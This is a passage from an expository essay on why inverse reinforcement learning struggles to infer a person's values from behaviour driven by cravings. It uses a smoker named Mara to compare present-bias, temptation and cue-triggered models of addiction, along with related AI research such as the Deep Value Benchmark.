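Armstrong and Mindermann measure such losses by regret, the difference between the best result the assistant could have achieved under the true reward function and the result it achieved. They use a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 to show that, whatever the assistant does, at least one reward function that fits the person's behaviour would leave it with at least half of the worst possible regret.

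The proof uses the reward function with the largest gap between the best and worst possible results. The assistant's regret is the distance from its own result up to the best one. Reversing every sign in the reward function makes the worst result the best, so the regret becomes the distance from the assistant's result down to the original worst. The two distances add up to the whole gap, so one of them must be at least half of it. For example, if the assistant doesn't know whether supplying Mara with cigarettes is worth +1 and withholding them −1, or the reverse, the wrong choice has a regret of 2. Tossing a coin has an expected regret of 1 either way, and no other strategy guarantees less.

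### Why more observation does not help

Some of the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, makes no difference to what is best for Mara. Other ambiguities disappear if the learner observes an optimal person in enough different environments. The ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains, because in each new environment the learner still observes only the behavior that the planner and the reward function produce together.

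Suppose the learner sees Mara ask her partner to hide the cigarettes. The cue-driven description explains this well, since she makes the request when nothing is prompting her to smoke. But the rational description also fits, because she may value rationing. The perverse description fits too, if she asks him to hide the cigarettes because she would rather have them within reach. Under the indifferent planner, the request is just another item on the list of things she does.

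New observations can still rule out particular planners. If Mara lights a cigarette in a bare room where nothing could have prompted her, a planner that needs an outside cue must be wrong. But a planner that also responds to memories would fit, and the value of smoking could stay at −1. Observation can rule out a reward function combined with a particular planner, but never the reward function itself, because some other planner will always make it fit the behavior.

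Mara's words don't solve this problem, because speaking is also behaviour. If she says "I wish I didn't smoke", a learner can treat this as evidence about her values only if it assumes that people usually try to tell the truth about their values. A rational Mara who likes smoking might say it to please her doctor, and a perverse Mara would say the opposite of what she meant. Assuming honesty is sensible, but it is an assumption about her planner, and her behaviour can't confirm it without another assumption of the same kind.

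A simulation by Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, illustrates what is at stake. They modelled a service that recommends one video a day. Some features of a video, such as its genre, appeal to the user's tastes, while others, such as cliffhangers, exploit her weaknesses. The probability that she watches to the end is

e^(−d² − t²)

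where d is the distance between the video and her tastes, and t is the distance between its tricks and her weaknesses. A system that knew both, and picked whatever she was most likely to finish, succeeded about 77 per cent of the time. But it left users worse off than if they had done something else, with an average score of −2.4 where other activities counted as 0. A system that picked the video closest to users' tastes succeeded only 46 per cent of the time and left them better off, at about +3.

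Gorman and Armstrong made up these users, so the exact figures mean little. But the formula predicts exactly the same viewing if you swap d and t, so a system could learn all ten of a user's characteristics from her viewing and still not know which five were her tastes.

### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a learner can't rule out the perverse and indifferent planners, far-fetched as they are, by preferring the simplest explanation. Scientists regularly use this preference to choose between theories that fit the same data, but it doesn't work for planners and reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue as follows.

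1. Any pair that fits Mara's behaviour can reproduce it, because applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy. So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Given the policy, it takes only a little extra code to construct three degenerate pairs. One has an indifferent planner and a reward of zero for everything. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever Mara does and 0 to anything else, with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward. The third reverses the signs of both the rewards and the planner.
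3. So these degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit.

Three of the four descriptions of Mara are degenerate pairs. The indifferent description is the first pair, the rational one is the second, and the perverse one is the third. Only the cue-driven description requires the learner to work out anything about her, such as what prompts her to smoke and how strongly.

Preferring simpler explanations can't show which of Mara's rewards are positive and which are negative either. If a planner and a set of rewards fit her behaviour, we can reverse all the rewards and have the planner reverse them back before acting. The predicted behaviour stays the same, and the description is only slightly longer. Even if a learner found the correct account of Mara's values, the exact opposite account would therefore look about equally simple.

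These proofs depend on which language the programs are written in, because the language affects a program's length. Someone could invent a language in which the correct account of Mara is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, one in which the constructions above need little code, and leave how little to intuition. This condition seems mild, because ordinary programming languages should meet it and you would already have to know the correct account of Mara to invent a language that favoured it.

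More seriously, the proofs don't show that the correct account is complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is and argue for this informally. A full account would have to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also depend on whose judgement of rationality it used. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Philosophers and scientists have also long looked for a simple theory of human rationality without finding one.

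The conjecture could be false, since the shortest program that reproduces Mara's behaviour might do so by representing what she values and how she goes wrong. The correct account would then be among the simplest, but it would only tie with the degenerate pairs and its own mirror image, so simplicity still couldn't pick it out. If the conjecture is true, the learner is worse off. Under a standard simplicity rule, each extra bit of program length halves a theory's initial probability, so an account 20 bits longer than another starts out about a million times less probable. More data wouldn't change that ratio, because both accounts predict the same behaviour.

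### How people manage it

Yet people judge each other's cravings all the time. Mara's partner probably has a good idea whether she smokes for pleasure or against her will, and her friends might well agree with him. The theorem applies to them too, since they can observe only her behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people interpret each other's behavior using shared normative assumptions.

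Many of these assumptions are so familiar that nobody thinks to state them. For example, Gorman and Armstrong note that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Other assumptions concern conflicts within a person, such as the assumption that her moral values matter more than her tastes. Programmers can build such assumptions into a system without realising it, for instance when they correct "obvious" errors in the data. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be too complex to write by hand. But a learner needs at least some examples that people have labelled with their judgements.

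In Mara's case, it might be useful to assume that what she arranges calmly in advance is a better guide to her values than what she does with a cigarette in front of her. This would favour the cue-driven description over the other three. Her friends can also suppose that her urges work like their own, which a machine can't do. However, agreement between people doesn't prove that they are right. Knobe's experiment on the true self suggests that people's judgements about which desires are genuine partly reflect what they approve of. A learner that adopted their assumptions would probably do well with a smoker who is desperate to stop, but it would do less well with one who has accepted the habit, because people disagree about which of that smoker's desires are genuine.

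### Looking inside the brain

A learner might do better if it could observe how Mara's brain produces her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand. Her opponent Bob bets as though his is stronger, and she calls rather than folds. She might want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she might be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet they lead to the same action.

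If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code. One version of the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. So we could use the code to distinguish between motives that we can't tell apart from her action in this hand.

Similarly, evidence about Mara's brain could count heavily against the perverse and indifferent descriptions. If one part of her brain responds to how pleasant things are, and damage to it changes what she chooses, it is hard to argue that she acts regardless of value. Robinson and Berridge's work on wanting and liking is the kind of evidence a learner would need to decide how much of her smoking is due to cues.

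But reading Alice's code only works if a variable named "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, and nobody has labelled the parts of Mara's brain. Experiments can connect a region's activity with pleasure, attention to cues, or deliberate judgement, but they can't show which of these counts as her values. Given the same scans, a hedonist would choose the activity that tracks pleasure, while Watson would choose whatever corresponds to her considered judgements and count some of her pleasures as mere appetites.

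### Assuming the form of the mistake

Kőszegi and Rabin argue that a person's choices can reveal both her preferences and her mistakes if we make some assumption about how she goes wrong.

One example is a woman who bets on coin flips. She can choose a bet that pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails, or one that pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails. If she has seen no previous flips, she takes the first, which pays more on average. After three heads in a row, she takes the second. After three tails, she makes the corresponding mistake in favour of heads. If we assume she cares about the money and not about which side comes up, she must believe that a run of one side makes the other more likely, which is the gambler's fallacy.

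After another three heads, she bets for fruit. She could have five oranges for heads and five apples for tails, but she chooses four apples for heads and four oranges for tails. This choice would be puzzling if she knew the coin was fair. But we know that she expects tails, so she must like four oranges better than five apples. Her choice reveals that she prefers oranges, even though her mistaken belief leads her to take the worse bet.

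This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because Kőszegi and Rabin assume that she doesn't care about the coin for its own sake. We can't rule out from her choices alone that she enjoys betting on tails after three heads and makes no mistake, but that explanation is contrived and doesn't help predict what she will do elsewhere.

The method could help with some of Mara's beliefs. Suppose she would bet money that she would still be irritable six months after her last cigarette. If withdrawal usually passes within weeks, her bet shows that she is mistaken, and a learner should treat her reluctance to quit as weaker evidence that she likes smoking. But if she has no false beliefs and still smokes against her judgement, no bet would reveal the problem.

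Kőszegi and Rabin also describe a study by Louis Giordano and colleagues (2002), who asked long-term heroin addicts how much they would pay for a future dose of buprenorphine, a heroin substitute. Those who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than those who were going without, although both groups were choosing for the same future situation. Kőszegi and Rabin infer that people underestimate a craving when they aren't feeling it. This is plausible, but the difference in price would be the same if the deprived addicts had overestimated how much they would want the dose. A learner can't tell which group was wrong without a further assumption about which state of mind lets people predict their wants more accurately.

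### What remains uncertain when the planner is known

Suppose the designers go further and specify the whole planner. They assume that Mara weighs the future correctly and makes only random errors, following the formula for noisy choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out what a learner could then infer. Even with unlimited data, it can't distinguish a reward function r from any other of the form

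r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ·E[Φ(s′)]

Here s is Mara's present situation, a is her action, s′ is the situation that follows, E is the average over what might follow, and γ reduces the weight of the future. Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each situation. The new reward function adds the number for her present situation and subtracts the discounted number for the next one. Over time these terms cancel out, except for the number for her starting situation, which she can't change, so they don't affect what she should do.

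This is enough to confuse pleasure with relief from withdrawal. Suppose Mara is always either craving or relieved. Smoking relieves her for one period before the craving returns, and γ is 0.9. The two reward functions below differ only by a Φ of about −5.26 when she is craving and −4.74 when she is relieved.

| | She likes smoking | She smokes to stop withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking while craving | 1 | 0 |
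| Going without while craving | 0 | −0.53 |
| Being relieved | 0 | 0 |

Once we include what happens later, smoking is about 0.53 better than going without in both columns, so both predict exactly the same behaviour. But a painless cure would deprive Mara of a lasting pleasure if the first column is true, while she would lose nothing if the second is.

A learner can reduce this ambiguity by observing Mara under different conditions. If she wore a nicotine patch that stopped the craving from returning, the two columns would predict different behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a 2022 proof that if actions have different enough consequences across environments, what a learner infers will carry over to new environments, even if it hasn't fully identified the reward function. But the learner still needs the right planner.

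An observer that assumes less about the planner can conclude less about the person's preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning what is best for her. If the observer assumes only that her average shortfall from the best choices shrinks towards zero, it can identify the action she prefers in each situation but can't in general learn anything more about her preferences. It might conclude that Mara prefers to smoke after dinner, for example, without learning how strongly she prefers it. The noisy-choice formula allows more precise estimates, but according to the paper, a person could follow it exactly only if she knew the value of every action perfectly.

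Another approach, used in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), is to set an upper limit on how far each person's choices fall short of optimal and keep every reward function consistent with that limit. Suppose that smoking is worth something between −1 and 1, not smoking is worth 0, and Mara smokes on 95 evenings out of 100. If the designers assume that she loses at most 0.19 an evening by choosing badly, the value of smoking must be at least −0.2. If they allow a loss of up to 0.95, it could be anything from −1 to 1. Whether the learner can rule out that smoking is seriously bad for her therefore depends on the limit the designers choose.

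*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) assumes instead that people make mistakes because attention takes effort. From someone's choices in several environments, the method infers a range of possibilities for what she wants and how much effort attention takes her. This could explain Mara lighting a cigarette without noticing, but it seems less suited to a craving, which takes up her attention.

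A learner could also try to learn the planner from examples, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes. It would train on many people's behaviour and their reward functions, then apply what it learned to Mara. This avoids having to describe every bias in advance, but someone still has to supply the reward functions for the training examples. For smokers, that means deciding who smokes out of craving and who smokes for pleasure.

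None of these methods is designed for a person who makes plans and then predictably breaks them. Economists often model such people as hyperbolic discounters, who give extra weight to whatever is about to happen. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the behaviour of hyperbolic discounters generally doesn't contain enough information to work out which policy would be best for them.

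## Inferring cravings with a model of self-control

When people make plans and then break them, both the plans and the breaches are evidence of what they value. A learner that allows only for random error has to average the two. If it instead assumes a particular kind of failure, it can use the disagreement between them to infer what the person values. It needs some assumption because behaviour alone is consistent with any reward function.

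### A cigarette now and harm later

Present bias means giving extra weight to what happens now, which leads people to reverse their earlier plans. Suppose a cigarette gives Mara 6 units of pleasure at once and does 10 units of harm to her health later, and she counts everything in the future at half its value. When the pack is in front of her, smoking is worth 6 − 5 = +1, so she smokes. A day ahead, she halves both the pleasure and the harm, so smoking is worth (6 − 10)/2 = −2 and she plans to abstain. Her tastes and information are the same both times.

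A learner that knows about the halving can work backwards from choices to the harm, h. It can take the pleasure of 6 as given, since that number only sets the unit.

- She smokes at midnight, so 6 − h/2 is above zero and h is below 12.
- She planned not to, so half of 6 − h is below zero and h is above 6.

The harm therefore lies between 6 and 12, and smoking is bad for her on balance. The midnight choice alone would allow any harm from 0 to 12, so the cigarette could be harmless.

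If the learner doesn't know how much she discounts the future, there is no upper limit on the harm. A harm of 60 would also fit, provided she counts later effects at less than a tenth of their value. But the learner could work out both the harm and the discount if it saw how strong each preference is. If a treat worth just over 1 is enough to stop her smoking at midnight, the harm as she feels it then must be about 5. If, a day ahead, she would give up nearly 4 units of tomorrow's pleasure to avoid tomorrow's cigarette, the full harm must be about 10, so at midnight she counts it at half its value.

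This approach treats Mara's plan as the better guide to her values. *Behavioral Public Economics* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2005) reports that economists who use the model usually do the same, and that critics object that her choice at midnight also revealed a preference. The economists reply that Mara judges a trade-off between one day and the next by the same standard on every day of her life except the earlier of those two days. If we treat her as a long series of selves and give each some say, the one that disagrees has almost no influence. But giving each self a say is itself a normative assumption.

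### The donut shop and the vegetarian café

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) largely introduced this approach to AI. Its simulated people discount hyperbolically, so a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. If k is 1 and a step is one day, $100 now is worth $100 to them, and $110 tomorrow is worth only $55. If both rewards are delayed by another thirty days, the $110 is worth $3.44 and the $100 is worth $3.23. The person therefore plans to wait for the $110, but takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

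Such a person's behavior also depends on whether she expects her preferences to reverse. A naive planner assumes that she will later weigh things as she does now, while a sophisticated planner correctly predicts the reversals. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people looking for lunch on a small grid of streets.

Alice, who is naive, sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route. The route passes a donut shop, and she goes in. If she had wanted a donut all along, she could have gone to another branch nearer to where she started. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated. She foresees what would happen at the donut shop, so she takes a longer route that avoids it and reaches the café.

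To infer tastes from a route, the program considers a large number of possible people. Each is a combination of tastes, beliefs about which places are open, a type of planning (naive, sophisticated or free of the bias), a discount rate k and a level of random error. It then applies Bayes' rule:

P(person | route) ∝ P(route | person) × P(person)

The program calculates how likely each possible person was to take the observed route, and multiplies that by how plausible the person was beforehand. For Alice's route this leaves two main explanations, a great deal of random error or naive planning. If she is naive, she must like the café more than the donut shop, or she wouldn't have set out for it. But she can't like it so much more that she would have walked past the donut shop. These two limits bound her preference in the same way that 6 and 12 bound Mara's harm.

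Beth's route also has an innocent explanation, since she might have been heading for a noodle shop along it without knowing the shop was closed. The program allows for this possibility unless its users specify that she knew.

In one example, the same person chooses where to have lunch three times. She ends up at the donut shop twice and at the café once, by Beth's detour. The program infers a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, while a program without time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts and treats the detour as an error. The detour is strong evidence for the café because someone who simply preferred donuts would hardly ever take it, whereas someone who prefers the café and gives in easily would often end up with donuts. The probability is still only slightly better than even because three lunches can't support much more.

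### Comparing the program with human judges

Evans and colleagues then tested whether people reason the same way. In their first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's or Beth's route after two earlier episodes that suggested a preference for the café. They knew that she had no false beliefs about the restaurants. They rated four explanations, including a wish for variety, from 1 to 3. The highest-rated explanation was giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding temptation for Beth.

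The second experiment left out the earlier episodes and the assurance about her beliefs, and asked people to write their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. People suggested temptation less often, and more often suggested that Alice didn't know about the nearer branch or liked the other one better. The program also ranked temptation lower, because temptation explains the route only if her tastes fall within a narrow range. So people put temptation first only when they had seen what she usually chose and knew that she wasn't mistaken about the restaurants.

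In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54 per cent of them concluded that the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the program's 0.59. The comparison is weak because the 54 per cent has a margin of error of 7 points either way, which includes an even split. It is also a share of people, whereas the 0.59 is a degree of confidence.

Even perfect agreement with human judgement would only show that the program had captured everyday assumptions about temptation, which may be wrong. Evans and colleagues said later work should prioritise finding a better standard and testing more realistic settings. Skalse and Abate later proved a result about hyperbolic discounters that limits what such a program can recover. Economists have made more progress with realistic settings. Allcott and colleagues (2021) fitted a model of habit and self-control to data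 from a randomised experiment and estimated that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use. A recommender could use such a figure to decide how far to discount the hours people spend scrolling. But the figure depends on the model as well as the data, and economists have other models of self-control.

### Temptation that costs something to resist

An open box of chocolates can make dieting harder even for someone who eats none of them, but in the present-bias model, a cigarette that Mara doesn't smoke has no effect on her. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, instead assume that people care about the options they have as well as the one they take. Their example is a person who in the morning prefers a vegetarian lunch but knows that she will crave a hamburger at noon. She would most like a menu with only the vegetarian dish. A menu with both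 is worse, because she has to resist the hamburger, and a menu with only the hamburger may be worse still.

They represent this with two rankings. The commitment ranking u is how she ranks the options when she can bind herself in advance, and the temptation ranking v is how strongly each one pulls at the moment of choice. She picks whatever has the highest u + v, and the value of having a set of options is

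highest (u + v) − highest v

Suppose not smoking scores 0 for Mara on both rankings, and smoking scores −4 on the commitment ranking (6 for pleasure minus 10 for harm). With no cigarettes in the flat, her evening is worth 0. If there is a pack and its pull is 3, she compares −4 + 3 with 0 and resists, but the effort lowers the evening's value by 3, to −3. If the pull is 5, she compares −4 + 5 with 0 and smokes, and the evening is worth −4, whereas resisting would have made it worth −5.

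In *Harmful Addiction* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005), the pull grows with recent use, so a heavy day of smoking could raise Mara's from 3 to 5. Gul and Pesendorfer call consumption compulsive if it differs from what the person would have chosen had she been able to commit, and a drug addictive if using it makes her later use more compulsive. A learner could apply these definitions using only her choices. Mara's smoking is compulsive if she would commit not to smoke but smokes when she hasn't been able to commit. If she would commit in the morning to an evening at the piano, and plays that evening even without the commitment, her playing is not compulsive.

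Gul and Pesendorfer describe a smoker who has thrown out his last pack and then visits a friend, who offers him a cigarette, which he takes. In their model, the offer harmed him, even though he wanted the cigarette once it was offered. A shopping app that advertised cigarettes to Mara at midnight would do the same harm and then record her purchase as a success. Yet once a pack is in front of her and its pull is 5, smoking is better for her than resisting, with a payoff of −4 rather than −5. Gul and Pesendorfer don't second-guess any choice a person makes from the options she has. A system built on their model would keep cigarettes out of Mara's sight but wouldn't urge her to resist once she had seen them.

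Bernheim and Rangel object that in the addiction version of the model, someone forced to abstain is equally well off no matter how much she used before, which conflicts with what we know about craving and withdrawal. Gao (2024), in *Quantity Limits on Addictive Goods*, asks whether temptation should count towards someone's well-being at all. The discomfort of resisting surely should, since it is unpleasant on any view. It is less clear that relief from that discomfort should count as a benefit of giving in.

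### Mistakes that cues set off

American visitors to London often look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. The obvious explanation is that they want to cross safely but look left out of habit. Bernheim and Rangel point out that a strict believer in revealed preference would have to conclude instead that the visitors badly want to look left, or want to be hurt. *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) treats much drug use as the same kind of mistake as looking the wrong way.

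Their model has two modes. In the cold mode a person considers all the consequences and chooses what she prefers, which can include using the drug. In the hot mode she always uses it, whatever she prefers. Cues such as a familiar street trigger the hot mode more easily the more she has used the drug, because her brain comes to overestimate the reward. She knows this about herself, so in the cold mode she may avoid such places, enter a clinic or take a medicine that makes her sick if she drinks alcohol.

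Part of the evidence is that plans to quit usually fail. Bernheim and Rangel cite figures for the year 2000, when 70 per cent of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely, 41 per cent tried to quit and stopped for at least a day, and only 4.7 per cent managed more than three months. Their earlier version, *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (2002), adds that reminding an addict of consequences he already knows about can stop him from using for a while, even in the middle of a craving. If he had already been weighing everything up, a reminder with no new information shouldn't have made a difference.

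A learner that adopted this model would ignore the choices Mara makes in the hot mode and learn from the rest. Its conclusions would therefore depend heavily on how many choices it classed as hot. She smoked on 95 evenings out of 100, which gave smoking a lead of 2.9 units. If 80 of those evenings were hot, she smoked on 15 of the 20 cold ones, and the lead shrinks to 1.1. If 90 were hot, she smoked on 5 of the 10 cold evenings and seems indifferent. If all 95 were hot, she smoked on none of the 5 cold evenings.

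Pennesi (2020), in *A foundation for cue-triggered behavior*, shows how a learner could avoid guessing, provided that it can observe the cues and rank them by intensity. A person's ranking of options in the presence of a cue is a mixture of a cold ranking and a hot one:

value = (1 − φ) × cold value + φ × hot value

The weight φ is 0 when there is no cue and rises to 1 as the cue reaches full strength. If Mara's cold value for smoking is −4, and her hot value is 6 because it leaves out the harm, the mixture is −4 + 10φ, so she smokes whenever φ is above 0.4. A learner that didn't record the cues would see her sometimes smoke and sometimes not, and could conclude that she doesn't much mind either way. If it did record them, it could look at what she chooses when there is no cue. An open keyboard may likewise prompt Mara to play the piano, but if she also arranges to practise when nothing has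 prompted her, her cold ranking favours playing.

We still need a reason for the learner to favor the cold ranking. Pennesi leaves open whether the cold ranking or the mixture should measure welfare. Bernheim and Rangel again weight a person's preferences by how long she holds them. Hot states are brief, so the cold preferences get nearly all the weight, even though a few hot moments may determine most of her drug use. This is persuasive for a former user who has one minute of intense craving a month, but less so for a heavy smoker who has cravings for most of the day.

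### What a commitment device reveals

A commitment device is a limit that people place on their own later choices. Mara's request that her partner hide the cigarettes is one, and it seems to show that she doesn't value her next cigarette as much as her smoking suggests. Each of the three models can explain the request, but what it reveals depends on the model.

| | Present bias | Temptation | Cue-triggered mistakes |
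|---|---|---|---|
| What cues do | Nothing. The bias is constant and affects every kind of choice | Nothing in themselves. A cigarette tempts her whenever she could have it | Set off the hot mode, more easily after heavy use |
| When she asks him to hide the pack | When she foresees that she would otherwise smoke | Even when she would otherwise resist | When she knows that cues could set her off |
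| Whether the craving is part of her welfare | The pleasure counts, but the extra weight she gives it doesn't | Yes, as a cost, whether or not she gives in | The pleasure counts, but the urge doesn't |

The learner can check whether present bias or the cue-triggered model better explains Mara's smoking. A constant present bias should also affect her saving and her visits to the dentist. If she is prudent about everything except cigarettes, and lapses mainly at parties, the cue-triggered model fits better. Bernheim and Rangel criticize present bias as an account of addiction on these grounds.

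Offering Mara different commitment devices would be another test. Suppose she can sign up for a fine worth 2 units, charged immediately each time she smokes. With present bias, smoking at midnight is now worth 6 − 2 − 5 = −1, so the fine stops her and she should welcome it. In the temptation model with a pull of 5, the fine also stops her, but the cigarette is just as tempting, so the value of her evening falls from −4 to −5 and she should refuse. In the hot mode she would smoke and pay, so the fine would only make her mistakes more expensive. A locked box would help her in all three cases. If she wanted the box and refused the fine, that would count against present bias, or at least against a version in which she can predict her own behavior.

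Gul and Pesendorfer use a 2002 opinion poll on a proposed cigarette tax in Connecticut as evidence for their model. The tax would have added 61 cents to a pack, and 66 per cent of the smokers polled opposed it. Gruber and Kőszegi's present-bias model implies that smokers should vote for a tax of at least a dollar a pack. But the poll can't separate the smokers Gul and Pesendorfer describe from those who are content to smoke or those who expect to quit next month without help, because both of these groups would oppose the tax too.

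Milder devices are harder to interpret. Mara's habit of buying single packs limits how much she can smoke at once. Gao extends the cue-triggered model to limits of this kind and finds that a tighter limit makes a person better off, as long as it still allows the amount she would choose if she considered only the present. A tighter limit may also lead her to use more on purpose. A recovering alcoholic who avoids bars for fear of losing control might start going to them if the law required staff to stop serving him. In one of Gao's simulations, tightening the limit from 10 units to 8 increased deliberate consumption at every level of addiction. A learner might therefore see Mara smoke more on calm evenings after she switched to single packs, and wrongly infer that she had come to like smoking more.

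The lack of a commitment device proves very little about whether someone struggles with cravings. Alice would never ask anyone to keep her away from donuts, because she doesn't expect to want them. A learner that looked only for hidden packs would classify naive smokers as contented, although they may have the most trouble with their cravings. To identify them, it would have to look for broken plans. Sophisticated people may not ask for help either. According to *Commitment and Self-Control*, people who are already tempted by the thought of future consumption may not want to prevent it, as when Mara looks forward at breakfast to that evening's cigarette.

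Using a commitment device doesn't always show that someone is trying to overcome a self-control problem. In a gym experiment by Mariana Carrera and colleagues, some people took up both a commitment to exercise more and a commitment to exercise less. The two commitments can't both have been meant to overcome the same weakness. Some people may have misunderstood the offer, or agreed because somebody asked them to.

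Even if every request is sincere, it supports a particular bias only in combination with the rest of the model. Bernheim and Rangel stress that some other set of preferences will always explain the same commitments without any mistake. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, for example, Mara hides her cigarettes and later smokes them without ever choosing wrongly. Gul and Pesendorfer say in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (2002) that, in finite settings, their model covers all the behaviour that time-inconsistent models generate. If so, a learner that saw only that behaviour could never rule out their model in favour of present bias.

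### When the assumed failure is the wrong one

*Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) shows that a record of delay needn't reveal present bias. Someone who means to quit smoking by the end of the year and does nothing until December may seem to be giving in day after day. But if the difficulty of quitting varies from day to day and the observer can't see it, a patient person may also wait for an easy day and become less choosy as the deadline approaches. Any pattern in which the chance of acting rises towards the deadline is consistent with any degree of present bias, given some distribution of difficulty.

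A learner that assumes the wrong degree of bias can misjudge whether smoking is good or bad for Mara. Suppose it finds that a treat worth 1 is just enough to stop her smoking at midnight, so the harm as she feels it is 5. The actual harm this implies depends on how much she discounts the future.

| Weight she gives to later effects | Inferred harm | Smoking on balance |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 5 | +1 |
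| Nine tenths | 5.6 | +0.4 |
| Half | 10 | −4 |

The sign changes at a weight of about 0.83. If Mara isn't biased but the learner assumes the halving, it will infer that every cigarette does her serious harm and try to stop her, even though she would be better off left alone.

A second observation doesn't necessarily correct the error. Suppose the true harm is 4 and Mara weighs the future correctly, but in the morning she expects the midnight cigarette to give her 3 units of pleasure when it will give her 6. She plans to abstain, because 3 − 4 is below zero, and at midnight she smokes, because 6 − 4 is above it. Present bias produces the same pair of choices. A learner that assumed the halving would again place the harm between 6 and 12. One that assumed no bias and went by her midnight choice would correctly place it below 6.

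These errors matter because all three models start from people who smoke more than they would have chosen in advance, yet they imply different taxes. In Gruber and Kőszegi's model, the best cigarette tax is higher than the harm smokers do to others would justify. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a tax on a drug always makes its users worse off. Bernheim and Rangel think the best tax may be lower than the harm to others would justify, because a tax barely affects use in the hot mode and takes money from people who are already suffering.

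So a learner shouldn't commit to one model too early. Evans and colleagues' program already assigns probabilities to several kinds of planner, and it could include tempted and cue-triggered ones too. It could act when the models lead to the same conclusion, as they do about the locked box, but would otherwise need more evidence. Bernheim and Rangel suggest, for example, that measuring a stress hormone might show which choices people made in a state that leads to mistakes. But a learner whose list of models left out mistaken forecasts would still go wrong in the last example.

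### Values and surface preferences in language models

Researchers have to write these models of failure by hand. A large language model is trained on a vast amount of text about what people want and how they go wrong, so it might learn to separate a person's values from the incidental features of her choices without an explicit planner. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests a version of this ability. In one example, a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, and these doctors all happen to practise family medicine. An assistant could infer that she values having a say in her treatment, or that she likes family doctors.

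The benchmark deliberately pairs a value with a surface preference, then reverses the pairing. A language model reads between 5 and 40 choices by a user who, for instance, always prefers an AI agent that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that is just and uses informal language. The model then predicts which agent the user would choose if the one that avoids harm used informal language and the one that is just used formal language. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value, and guessing would give 0.5. The benchmark uses eleven values, such as keeping promises, repairing past wrongs and respecting tradition, and twenty surface preferences that crowdworkers had rated as shallow.

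The nine models scored 0.30 on average, and all nine scored below chance. In a comparison of prompts, scores with the standard prompt ranged from 0.23 to 0.40. Showing the models more choices made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling them to follow the underlying value raised the average to 0.33, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, apparently because they kept mentioning the surface features in their reasoning. They followed tradition more often than any other value, at 0.51.

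The user's past choices fit both explanations equally well, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the value isn't always the reasonable prediction, so a low score isn't exactly a mistake. But scores this far below 0.5 show that the models consistently preferred the surface explanation. They did well when told which values the options embodied, which suggests that they had trouble inferring the value from a series of choices. People who knew the user's value predicted her choice 91 per cent of the time in a simpler version of the task, but that doesn't show how well they would have inferred the value from her past choices.

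The tested models all date from April 2025 or earlier, so newer models may score differently. The results are also only indirect evidence about cravings. Ashkinaze and colleagues define deep values partly by Frankfurt's second-order desires, but the user in their test always acts on the value she holds. An assistant observing Mara would have a harder task, because most of her choices about smoking may go against what she values. A benchmark for cravings would need users who usually choose what they wish they didn't want and only occasionally do something like take Beth's detour.

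## Ratings, self-imposed limits and abstention trials as evidence

If Mara usually smokes against her own judgement, a longer record of her smoking won't help a learner much. The learner could instead ask her to rate her cigarettes, offer her ways to limit them, or see how she gets on without them for a few weeks. Researchers have tried all three methods, more often with social media, videos and chatbots than with drugs.

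### Ratings

People often rate things differently from how they choose them. Someone may pick a celebrity clip over a documentary every evening and still give documentaries the higher ratings. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, use this gap to separate two values that an item has for a given person. Enrichment (u) is what she genuinely wants to get out of it, and temptation (v) is its immediate appeal. Both affect her choices and her ratings, but in different proportions:

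choice score = c × u + (1 − c) × v

rating score = f × u + (1 − f) × v

The weights c and f lie between 0 and 1. She picks the option with the highest choice score and gives better ratings to items with higher rating scores. Anwar and colleagues assume that f is larger than c, because people usually reflect more when they rate something than when they pick it.

Suppose c is 0.25 and f is 0.75.

| | Enrichment (u) | Temptation (v) | Choice score | Rating score |
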